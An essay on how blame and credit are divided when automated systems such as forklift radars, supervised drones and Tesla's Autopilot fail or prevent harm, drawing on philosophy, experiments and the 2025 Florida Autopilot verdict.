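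The philosopher Michael Zimmerman offers a way to accept both points by distinguishing how much someone is to blame from how many things she is to blame for. On this view, both operators reversed carelessly and are equally blameworthy, but one is also to blame for an injury. This seems right for the forklift because it explains why only one operator has a victim to compensate, without implying that the other is a better person or a safer driver.

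So preventing a crash does not reduce the operator's blame for the error that nearly caused it. Having a reliable backup can reduce that blame, because careless reversing then adds less risk, but the reduction applies equally to the operator whose radar failed, since she had the same reason to rely on hers.

An employer that punishes only collisions is in effect punishing operators by chance. With the radar on, one dangerous error in ten leads to a collision, so the penalty would have to be ten times as heavy to deter carelessness as much as a penalty for every error. Responding to the radar's stops would be fairer, but 100 of the 109 stops a year are needless, so punishing them all would mostly punish operators who had done nothing wrong. It would also give operators a reason to switch the radar off. Talking with the operator after each stop that a manager has checked avoids both problems.

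Stuart and Kneer's human versions of Jarvis suggest that outcomes don't always affect ordinary judgements. Participants blamed the employee more if people fell ill when he hadn't known about the pollution, but the outcome made no significant difference when he had. If the same holds for vehicles, people would blame an operator who knowingly took a risk about as much whether or not the radar saved her. Neither their study nor that of Longin and colleagues, in which Alex braked when he should have, included such an operator.

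### Credit for supervising a machine that works

Suppose a remote supervisor oversees ten self-driving forklifts for a year without an accident and never needs to press the stop button. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021) that automation can leave workers with no real claim to the results of their work. They call this an achievement gap. It is the reverse of the better-known responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody seems to be at fault.

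The argument is convincing for the driving, because an achievement normally requires a person's own skill and effort to produce the result, and the supervisor steered nothing. It is less convincing for the supervision. A lifeguard who watches the water carefully all summer has done her job well even if nobody needs rescuing. The same is true of a supervisor who was ready to stop a truck at any moment.

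He and a supervisor who slept both had a year without accidents because of the trucks, so the accident record can't be used to tell them apart. An employer that wants to credit vigilance has to measure it directly, for instance by sending occasional test alerts and recording how quickly the supervisor responds.

One could object that people have always received credit for work that tools partly do. A photographer gets credit for a picture even though the camera set the exposure, because she chose what to photograph and when. By this reasoning, a supervisor can earn credit for the choices he still makes, such as which routes the trucks may use or when to take one out of service. If his job is only to wait for alerts, he makes few such choices, and most of the credit for the driving goes to the engineers and to whoever chose the trucks.

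The way the public divides duties and credit may widen the gap. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments, with 200 participants each, on bail decisions by people and by AI systems. Participants assigned humans more of the forward-looking kinds of responsibility, such as the task itself and the obligation to protect the defendant's rights. The researchers found no difference between humans and AI in the backward-looking kinds, which include blame, praise and liability. If people see a self-driving forklift the same way, they will assign more of the duty to the supervisor but give the machine as much praise as they would give a human.

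That can be fair to the supervisor. People generally have to do more than their job to earn praise, but they can be blamed for failing to do it. Nobody praises a night watchman after each uneventful night, yet he is at fault if he leaves the door open. The arrangement becomes unfair when the job demands more attention than people can sustain, because the supervisor is then blamed for lapses he can't prevent and gets no credit for the hours he stayed alert.

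### "I was already braking"

Operators may also claim more credit than they are due. Longin cites research by El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022) in which people who took risky gambles together gave themselves a larger share of the credit when a gamble paid off than of the blame when it didn't. Their partners were human, however, and people may treat machines differently. In Nyilasy and colleagues' lending experiments, participants who imagined themselves as the employee did not shift the blame to the AI, but unlike an operator facing her manager after a near miss, they had no job or reputation to protect. The truck's maker also has an interest in claiming credit, because preventing accidents helps it sell trucks.

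A good log can often settle whether the machine prevented a collision. Suppose the forklift is moving at 15 km/h when the radar brakes it 3.5 metres from a colleague, and the operator says she was about to stop anyway. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, the truck needs 2.9 metres to stop. If she pressed the pedal 0.1 seconds after the radar acted, without the radar the truck would have travelled another 0.4 metres before braking and stopped after 3.3 metres, just short of him. If she pressed it 0.3 seconds after the radar acted, the truck would have needed 4.1 metres and hit him.

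Someone reading the log could still give her too much credit, because the jolt of the radar's braking may have made her press the pedal. A press 0.1 seconds after the jolt is too quick to be a reaction to it, so she had seen her colleague herself and would have stopped without help. A press after half a second could be a reaction to either the jolt or the sight of her colleague.

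## Whether the machine, its maker or the supervisor can bear the blame

A log may prove that a radar failed to brake, but blaming the radar, its maker or the person supervising the truck requires a further argument. Philosophers usually hold that someone is morally responsible for a harm only if she has control, knowledge and capacity. She has control if she contributed to the harm and could have prevented it. She has knowledge if she saw the risk or should have seen it. She has the capacity to answer for her acts if she understands the reasons against them and can explain herself, accept criticism and change.

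Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, apply similar conditions to people who supervise drones. They add that the dominant accounts reserve moral agency for beings with the abilities of a normal adult human, which excludes small children, animals and computers. The table applies the conditions to a self-driving forklift that hits a colleague while a supervisor sits at a desk with a stop button.

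| Candidate | Control | Knowledge | Can answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck | Yes, if it could have braked | Detects objects but doesn't grasp what an injury is | No, on most accounts |
| The supervisor | Only if he had time to stop it | Depends on his training and the alerts | Yes |
| An engineer at the maker | Over one part of the design, months earlier | Often knows only that part | Yes |
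| The maker as a company | Over design, testing and warnings | Has test results and complaints | Yes, through its managers |

### Blaming the machine

On the usual view, blaming the truck is a mistake because it can't regret the injury and a penalty would mean nothing to it. The mistake can also cause practical problems. Faas and colleagues warn that supervisors who regard an AI as a moral agent may falsely assume that its recommendations already reflect moral considerations.

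Better software doesn't obviously change this. A forklift with a language model could produce a fluent explanation and an apology, and it might drive more carefully after an update. Someone who thinks answering for an act requires nothing more could treat the truck as a borderline case. But most people would expect a person who apologises to care about whoever was hurt, and a fluent apology is poor evidence that the truck cares.

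People who blame a machine may really mean the company behind it. Avery found that it made little difference whether participants rated the AI, its developers or the company, and Faas and colleagues found that drone supervisors held the AI and its developer about equally responsible. Both results fit this reading, but they would also appear if people regarded the machine as another culprit alongside its maker.

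Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* tested whether people blame humans less when they blame an AI more. In the first of three studies, 180 participants read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point in their rating of how much of a mind the AI had, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company.

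In another study, Joo gave the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film. Participants blamed it more than an AI without these details, but they didn't blame the company any less. They had rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. In a third study, Joo went back to asking participants to divide 100% of the blame, and the company's share fell again, although the result was barely significant even on a one-tailed test. So the evidence that a humanlike machine takes blame away from a company depends on making people divide a fixed total. The company still received more blame than the AI.

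Companies and institutions can still try to use a machine as a scapegoat. Joo describes how Stanford Medical Center left nearly all of its more than 1,300 resident physicians out of an early distribution of Covid vaccine. Its leaders apologised but blamed "very complex algorithms". Some of the residents then chanted "Algorithm sucks", although people had chosen the algorithm and could have checked its list.

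A machine can be at fault in a limited sense. A radar can fail at its job, like a smoke alarm with a flat battery. Calling the radar faulty in this sense means that its failure helped to cause the injury and that somebody should repair it or take it out of service. This criticism is useful to an investigator, provided she also asks who should have found the fault earlier.

### The supervisor as a moral crumple zone

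The opposite danger is that a person takes the blame for what a machine did. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator even if she had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Nobody has to intend this, and Elish thinks it often results from how engineers and regulators set up the system and how journalists report the accident.

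One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. The plant's managers had also let a clogging problem continue for weeks. Yet within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error.

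Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The stall warning then misled the crew, because it stopped at extreme angles, when the computer rejected the readings, and started again whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose.

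Elish argues that certification helps shift blame to the pilot. Under the rules she describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, no certified part of the machine has failed, so the failure seems to be the pilot's alone. A forklift maker could get the same result by testing whether its truck sends an alert, but not whether a supervisor of ten trucks can respond to it.

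Operators don't always take the blame for a machine's failure. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. Its display indicated that it had delivered no dose, so the technicians had no way of knowing. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are more likely to take the blame for a machine's failure when the accident gets immediate publicity and they could see that something was wrong.

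The strongest objection to the crumple zone idea is that some supervisors accept the job of watching, are able to do it, and neglect it. *What's my role?* (2024) treats Uber's safety driver as blameworthy for insufficient monitoring, though it also faults the company. If blaming a supervisor always counted as a crumple zone, the idea would excuse someone who slept through a shift. Elish's examples don't support such a broad use. She accepts that the plant operators' actions made the accident worse, and says the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall.

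The idea of a crumple zone works best as a criticism of blame that is out of proportion to what the operator could do. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which concerns military teams, says that an operator in a crumple zone may be blameworthy, but could not have caused the harm without the technology around her. It uses the term "moral injury" for the damage to someone who carries the blame for a whole system. An operator can suffer this injury even if she was partly at fault.

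*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) offers a way to tell neglect from an impossible job by examining whether the role demanded too much or conflicted with the person's other duties. If each of ten forklifts sends its supervisor six alerts an hour and each alert takes him 30 seconds, he is busy for half of every hour. If the alerts come at random, about half of them arrive while he is still dealing with another. If he misses one of these because he was attending to a different truck, he has done his job as well as anyone could, but he does not have that excuse if he misses one while watching a film when the other trucks are quiet.

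Agreeing to supervise matters less than it may seem. A supervisor can promise to watch ten trucks without knowing how often their alerts will overlap, while the employer that set the number of trucks could have worked it out. The supervisor's promise makes him answerable for trying, but he still can't attend to two alerts at once.

### What the maker could foresee, and who within it

Makers usually meet the knowledge condition more easily than operators, because they have test results and reports from many customers. They can meet it without foreseeing a particular accident. Airbus couldn't have known that flight 447 would run into ice crystals, but it had already recognised that the airspeed sensors on that model could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. How much Airbus can be blamed depends on how serious the known failures were and how quickly anyone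 could have fitted new sensors.

Carmakers can also foresee that drivers will respond badly to a sudden handover. Elish reports that Google concluded it could not reasonably solve this problem and changed the focus of its self-driving car programme as a result. A competitor that still relies on such handovers can hardly claim that their failure was unforeseeable. It would need evidence that its drivers cope better, or that the car prevents enough other crashes to justify the risk.

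Identifying who within a company is to blame is harder. Philosophers and computer ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Suppose an engineer sets the forklift's radar to ignore motionless objects because pallets keep stopping the truck. A colleague tests the radar only with moving dummies, since the test plan doesn't mention standing ones. The writer of the manual never hears about the setting. A truck then hits a man who is standing still. Each employee acted defensibly given what they knew, and none knew that the truck would neither stop for a motionless person nor warn its operator.

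But the company had all the information it needed. It could have appointed someone to compare the settings, the tests and the manual, and if it didn't, the company is at fault even if no engineer deserves much blame. Unlike a radar, a company can answer for what it did. Its managers can explain the decision, apologise, pay the victim and reorganise the work, and they understand why they should. A company can therefore be morally at fault even if, as a critic might object, it has no mind.

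The case of Uber's self-driving unit shows how hard it can be to trace blame from a company to an individual. *What's my role?* holds the unit morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but names no individual decision-makers because the information wasn't available. It holds the unit only causally responsible for its weak risk analysis, which may not have been voluntary because staff feared for the organisation's survival and felt unable to raise safety concerns. This excuse is reasonable for an engineer under pressure, but much less so for the managers who created the pressure.

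### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that in certain cases none of these candidates is to blame. Andreas Matthias made the argument in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a related one in 2007 for autonomous weapons. It can be set out like this:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
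2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that nobody could have predicted or controlled.
3. Such behaviour sometimes harms people.
4. The machine itself can't be to blame, because it can't answer for its acts.
5. So some harms that machines cause are nobody's fault, even though they would have been somebody's fault if a person had done the same thing.

The argument applies poorly to the forklift's radar. Nobody can predict which error it will miss, but the maker knows that it misses about one in ten. The argument applies better to a self-driving truck that keeps learning on the job. Suppose people in high-visibility vests always step aside for it, so it learns to pass them more and more closely, until it hits one who didn't hear it coming. The truck's engineers didn't write that rule and perhaps never imagined it.

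The most common reply is that someone can still be to blame even though the habit was unpredictable. *In the loop, out of sync* reports that Köhler and colleagues think the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. The engineers could still foresee that a truck that keeps learning may pick up dangerous habits. If they didn't limit what it could learn or check how closely it passed people, they were negligent. If they knew the danger and sold the truck anyway, they were reckless.

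Ordinary people also consider whether harm was foreseeable when they assign blame. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues, this led participants to hold the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for injuring a pedestrian than passengers in ordinary taxis, although neither group was in control. That is harsh on someone who merely rides in a robotaxi, since she knows no more about its software than about a taxi driver's eyesight. Foreseeability is a fairer reason to blame the company that tested the car.

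The reply leaves some cases open. Suppose the maker limited the truck's learning, tested it thoroughly and monitored it every day, and it still hurt someone in a way that no reasonable check would have caught. Then nobody was negligent. One can accept this as an accident, as people do when a healthy tree falls on a car. But the truck is a product that a company put in the warehouse for profit, and the victim may feel that the company owes him more than sympathy.

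Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, try to meet that demand without inventing a fault. They discuss software agents that act for a user, such as one that answers her letters and forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. The user gave up control over individual messages by delegating the work, so a theory that required such control would leave a responsibility gap every time. Baum and colleagues think she is answerable whether or not she was at fault, because her role gave her a duty to guard against such harm and she could have taken precautions earlier. She owes the people affected an explanation of the instructions she gave and how she checked and revised them.

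On this view, more than one party is usually responsible, because the company that supplies the system and the organisation that deploys it each have their own duties. Baum and colleagues regard having several responsible parties as a manageable problem. In the truck case, the maker and the employer would each have to explain their precautions to the injured man. That would give him much of what he wants, but it isn't blame. If the precautions were good, the conclusion would be that nobody did anything wrong, and a defender of the gap can say that this is what they were arguing.

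So true gaps are probably rare for machines like those in the forklift example. More often, several people are partly at fault and outsiders can't tell how much each of them knew.

### Meaningful human control

Both sides of this dispute have reason to arrange the work so that someone is clearly responsible before an accident happens. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that an automated system should stay under meaningful human control, which has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

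Tracking doesn't require anyone to hold the controls. If a forklift slows down near the canteen at lunchtime because its supervisor wants people to be safe there, it is tracking his reason, even while he is looking at another truck. As Baum and colleagues explain, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguished proximal reasons, which are close to the action, from distal ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car could respond perfectly to each reason to brake or merge and still fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely instead of quickly.

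The framework's condition for meaningful human control is incomplete because it doesn't specify whose reasons the machine should follow. Linde's device, which does not react to a person who has stood still for a second, presumably responds to the maker's reason for avoiding needless stops, but it doesn't respond to the operator's reason for not hitting anybody. Whether the device is under meaningful human control depends on which of these reasons it ought to follow.

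An employer could also meet the tracing condition only on paper, by naming a supervisor for every truck and announcing that responsibility is now clear. This would create the crumple zone that Elish describes. Applied strictly, the condition rules this out, because the supervisor has to understand the truck and be properly placed to answer for it. But an employer that wants to pass an audit has a strong incentive to apply it loosely.

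The second experiment in *In the loop, out of sync* provides some evidence on whether the public allocates blame in line with these conditions. Its 520 participants read about the hospital AI that wrongly gave a patient low priority. When the system failed the tracking and tracing conditions, participants assigned more responsibility to the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it, but no less to the nurse. So bad design may increase the blame on designers without reducing it for the person closest to the patient.

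George and colleagues designed their simulator study to measure whether drivers experience meaningful human control. They started from four properties that earlier researchers had derived from tracking and tracing. The system should operate only in conditions where its use is morally acceptable. The human and the machine should have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation. The human should have enough ability and authority to control the outcome. Each of the machine's actions should be linked to someone who is aware of her responsibility.

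The researchers left out the first property because it was the same in both ways of sharing the wheel. For the others, each of the 24 drivers rated statements from 1 to 10 after every automated drive, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and what drivers did. They confirmed only the one described earlier, between steering against the automation and feeling that the car didn't understand. That link remains statistically significant after correcting for the 15 tests.

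Contrary to the researchers' predictions, drivers who took over more often, or steered further from the automation's planned path, did not reliably feel more responsible. Drivers who reacted later to the silent failure felt more in control, which was also the reverse of what was predicted. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may make a driver more aware of her own influence. If so, how in control a driver feels is a poor guide to how safely she is supervising.

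In their written comments, some drivers said they felt responsible because they knew supervising was their job, even when they weren't steering. Others felt less responsible on monotonous stretches, or when the wheel seemed to force them into a move. One driver felt less responsible because the car could have completed the manoeuvre on its own.

A deeper problem is that the car followed a fixed, pre-recorded path regardless of what the driver wanted, yet careful tuning of the forces on the wheel could apparently make a driver feel understood. George and colleagues point this out. A maker could therefore score well on such a questionnaire without building a car that tracks the driver's reasons at all. The study is best seen as a first attempt to measure perceived control. Testing the tracking condition itself would require changing a driver's reasons and observing whether the car's behavior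 changes.

### How people in the role judge themselves

In most research on blame, outsiders judge who is to blame. Faas and colleagues instead had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten flights of 40 seconds. In each flight the drone got into trouble, such as bad weather, and handed control to the participant. Ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI left all six actions available to some participants and greyed out the unsafe ones for others, leaving four, two or one. In the last flight every action led to a crash.

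Participants who had only one action to choose from felt less responsible for the crash than the rest. They also felt they had caused it less and knew less about the situation. Whether the others had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. This suggests that designers can remove most bad options without making supervisors feel the decision is no longer theirs, as long as a real choice remains.

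Nobody in the study could have prevented the last crash, whether they had six actions available or only one. A participant with six actions couldn't know this, and she felt responsible because she appeared to have a choice. Faas and colleagues see an ethical risk that a designer could offer pseudo-choices, which make a supervisor feel responsible and look responsible to others without giving her a real chance to prevent harm.

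Earlier flights may also have affected participants' answers. Those with one action made better decisions in the first nine flights, because the AI had left them only the correct one. The others probably crashed more often through their own mistakes, and may have felt more responsible partly for that reason. Participants with two actions didn't make significantly better decisions than those with six. Only the restriction to one action made the drone safer, and it was also the only one that reduced the supervisor's sense of responsibility. Faas and colleagues ask whether a law should require a human supervisor in such a case.

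*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) compared people who do a task with people who watch. Sixty engineering students worked in pairs. One student, the actor, judged from the height of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, with help from an alert system. The other sat behind the actor and watched. Each pair used two alert systems, one about as good as the actor's unaided judgment and one much better. Both students then rated how much the actor had contributed.

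The table converts their ratings from a 1-to-7 scale into percentages and shows them next to the ResQu model's figures for the share that came from the actor.

| Actor's contribution | Weaker alert system | Better alert system |
|---|---|---|
| If the actor had used the alerts optimally | 69% | 12% |
| As measured from what the actor did | 81% | 49% |
| As rated by actors | 58% | 25% |
| As rated by observers | 53% | 35% |

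Actors recognised that they mattered much less with the better system, while observers saw a smaller difference between the two systems. Douer and Meyer conclude that managers may hold operators responsible for bad outcomes when the operators were right to trust the machine. That danger is real, but these actors trusted the better system less than they should have. By this rough conversion, the observers' figure of 35% was closer to the actors' actual contribution than the actors' own figure of 25%.

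The actors also rated the weaker system's ability below their own, although the experiment had made the two equal. Observers who saw the weaker system first rated its ability about as highly as the actor's. An operator who says "the alarm is useless" after an accident may therefore be sincere but wrong. However, self-defence doesn't fully explain how people rate responsibility. In Douer and Meyer's earlier experiment, people who had done the task judged another person in the same position almost exactly as they judged themselves. Experience of the task may matter more than whether people are judging themselves or someone else. If so, a manager could judge operators more accurately after doing their job for a day.

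The Himeji ambulance staff judged their own profession more harshly than these students judged themselves. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi found that 19 of the 34 held the crew mainly responsible for a crash in emergency driving, compared with 21 for a crash in ordinary driving. Thirty named the same party in both cases, and 26 of them gave it the same share of responsibility. Those who named the fire department gave it about 68% of the responsibility, well below the share that others gave the crew.

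This is surprising by the usual conditions for blame, since the crew would not be driving. The staff may have assumed that a crew member would still be watching the road. Professional duty seems to matter too, since all four respondents who wrote about the operator's responsibility had named the crew in both conditions. Four respondents also wrote that responsibility was unclear or depended on who had control. This sense of duty is admirable in a paramedic, but an employer shouldn't treat it as proof that she could have prevented the crash.

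## How courts and legislators divide responsibility

Courts have to divide responsibility for an injury even when the people involved can't agree on blame, because somebody has to bear the cost. They apply separate tests to the operator, the employer and the maker, so a maker can be liable when its machine fails to intervene, even if the operator behaved much worse.

### Legal tests for a missed intervention

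Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others. A forklift operator who reverses while reading her phone is negligent whether or not her truck has a radar. Her employer may be negligent too if it knows that operators have stopped looking behind them and does nothing.

When several parties contribute to an injury, a jury can divide the responsibility in percentages under comparative fault. Suppose it assigns 70% to the operator and 30% to the radar's maker, and the injured colleague has lost $1 million. In Florida and some other American states, each party generally pays only its own share, so the maker owes $300,000. Elsewhere the colleague can often collect the whole million from the maker, which must then try to recover $700,000 from the operator. If the operator herself is hurt, her share of the fault reduces what she can recover, and in most states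 she would get nothing because she was more at fault than the maker.

Makers can also be held strictly liable for defective products, even if no one was careless. American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and the product isn't reasonably safe without that design.

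The two tests can lead to different results for a radar that ignores people who stand still. An ordinary operator might well expect it to brake for them, which would make it defective under the consumer-expectation test. Under the risk-utility test, the injured man has to propose a better setting, and the maker can reply that this setting would cause too many needless stops. If the man proposed the sensitive setting, the maker would win on the figures used earlier, because that setting prevented every collision but did more harm overall than the normal one.

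A well-designed product can still be defective if the maker fails to warn of its dangers. The maker generally needn't warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about. It must also allow for foreseeable misuse, such as an operator relying too much on the radar, but not for every misuse someone might invent, such as using the radar to stop the truck as a stunt.

The law rarely requires a stranger to rescue anyone, so the visitor at the warehouse gate owes the injured colleague nothing. But a party that undertakes to protect people can acquire a duty to use reasonable care if they rely on that protection. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart*, a 1930 American case, a railway had kept a watchman at a crossing, and a man who knew about the watchman was hurt when no warning came. The court held that the railway could not lead people to rely on a watchman and then withdraw the protection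 without telling them. American courts can extend this duty to bystanders who are hurt because somebody else relied on the protection.

This rule closely matches the argument from invited reliance. An employer that installs radars, trains operators to rely on them and then lets them break without telling anyone is in much the same position as the railway. But people who sue the maker of a machine usually use the tests for defective products, as the victims of a Tesla crash in Florida did.

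### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road near his home in Key Largo. Autopilot was steering. It limited the car to 45 mph on roads like this, but McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down to the floor for it.

The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The impact killed Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Angulo.

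The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) states that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. The driver, McGee, agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which gave him about 11 seconds at the speed he was travelling.

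McGee was supervising the automation steering his car, with emergency braking as a backup. He failed to correct the automation as it steered him off the end of the road, and the emergency braking did not compensate for his mistake.

The driver told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and he later accepted that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on. He also knew that the car would not stop for stop signs. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car. Judge Beth Bloom wrote that a juror could see him as a captain who was responsible for the voyage but believed that his copilot could step in.

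It is harder to establish where McGee got that belief. Tesla had stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons", but there was no evidence that he had seen it. He had probably watched online videos, including one in which drivers took their hands off the wheel. Tesla warned in the owner's manual that drivers should never depend on emergency braking and should use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads. McGee had not read the manual, and the car let him switch Autosteer on anyway.

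Tesla also had a record of the driver's behavior. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, nearly twice a week. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the night of the crash, he had already been locked out once, and one more chime would have locked him out again.

### What the judge left for the jury

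Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and asked Bloom to end the case before trial, which a judge can do if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. In June 2025 Bloom rejected this argument, because an injury can have more than one legal cause as long as each is substantial. She found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made drivers, and McGee in particular, complacent.

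The judge dismissed two of the claims. The manufacturing defect claim failed because the plaintiffs could not show that anything had gone wrong in making this particular car. The claim over Tesla's misleading statements failed because Florida requires the injured person to have relied on the statement. McGee, the driver, might have relied on what Tesla said about Autopilot, but the people he hit had not. The requirement makes sense for an investor who loses money on bad advice, but it leaves out the bystanders whom a driver's false belief is most likely to hurt.

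Tesla answered the failure-to-warn claim by arguing that everyone knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom thought the danger that had to be obvious was that of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and Tesla's own publicity gave reasonable people grounds to think this was safe. The distinction is sound, because a driver can know that looking away is dangerous in general and still badly misjudge how much Autopilot reduces the danger.

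Bloom also found that the messages on the car's display might not be adequate warnings, since they told drivers to pay attention without mentioning injury or death, although the manual mentioned both. In Florida, a user who never reads a warning usually can't challenge its wording, but the plaintiffs argued that the electronic manual was hard to access through the car's touchscreen. Bloom left that dispute to the jury.

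### Three features the car lacked

At trial, the plaintiffs identified three features that they said would have made the car reasonably safe. Tesla (2025) answered each in the motion it filed after losing. The table sets out both sides' arguments.

| Missing feature | The plaintiffs' case | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which would block Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Tesla's manual ruled out roads like this one, and Cadillac already used geofencing | Only one car in 2019 had it, and that car's system was hands-free, unlike Autopilot |
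| Better monitoring of the driver | The existing system did not keep drivers attentive, and McGee could easily clear a lockout | Only four cars used cameras, and McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
| Braking for hazards outside the lane | The car had detected the Tahoe and the end of the road | No car of 2019 could have stopped, and McGee was pressing the accelerator |

Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly showed the jury clips of the car's system detecting the stop line, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. The clips make the crash look easy to prevent. Tesla said the detections came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and was not connected to the brakes. It added that a car that braked for everything it detected outside its lane would often brake unnecessarily,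 and the car behind might hit it.

Tesla has a strong answer on braking. Emergency braking in 2019 was designed mainly for the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and the plaintiffs never named a car that could have stopped. Tesla's expert tested other cars at night against the side of a Tahoe, at about the speed McGee was driving, but he weakened the tests by leaving the cars' driver-assistance systems off. Tesla considered this realistic because McGee had overridden Autopilot with the accelerator, while the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's safety features should still have been working. Bloom let the jury hear about the tests and decide.

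The same answer doesn't work for geofencing or monitoring, because neither needed to detect the Tahoe. Either could have kept Autopilot off that evening, long before McGee dropped his phone. A longer lockout would not have needed a new sensor either. McGee had had 23 forced shutdowns, and Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three.

Causation is the weak point of the plaintiffs' case on those two features. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, as many drivers do. Other people have also run that stop sign in ordinary cars. Tesla pointed out that he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which looks more like recklessness than complacency. But a driver may be much less willing to bend down to the floor at 62 mph when nothing else is steering. The plaintiffs only had to show that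 the defect was more likely than not a substantial cause, and a jury could reasonably have decided either way.

### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.57 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee paid none of these damages because he had settled with the plaintiffs separately and wasn't a defendant, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains.

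The jury held McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, a less even split than the nearly equal ratings in Awad and colleagues' representative survey. Tesla owed so much despite bearing a third of the responsibility because the percentages divide only the compensation. Punitive damages depend on how badly the company itself behaved, and nobody had asked this jury to punish McGee.

The plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million before the trial. Tesla refused, and the jury awarded four times as much (Fortune, 2025). Tesla then asked Judge Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or at least reduce the award. She refused in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she held that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

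The result depended partly on who was hurt. If McGee had been the one suing, he would have recovered nothing in most states because he was 67% at fault. A maker can therefore be equally at fault in two crashes and pay only in the one that injures a bystander. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

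### Whether a maker must add protective features

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). Business groups support Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that a maker has to sell a reasonably safe product but need not add every feature that might stop a reckless user. The plaintiffs claimed that this car needed geofencing, cameras and braking for hazards outside the lane because it had Autopilot, not that all cars need them. Tesla might therefore have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance, and the Chamber expects other companies to draw this conclusion and leave out features that save lives.

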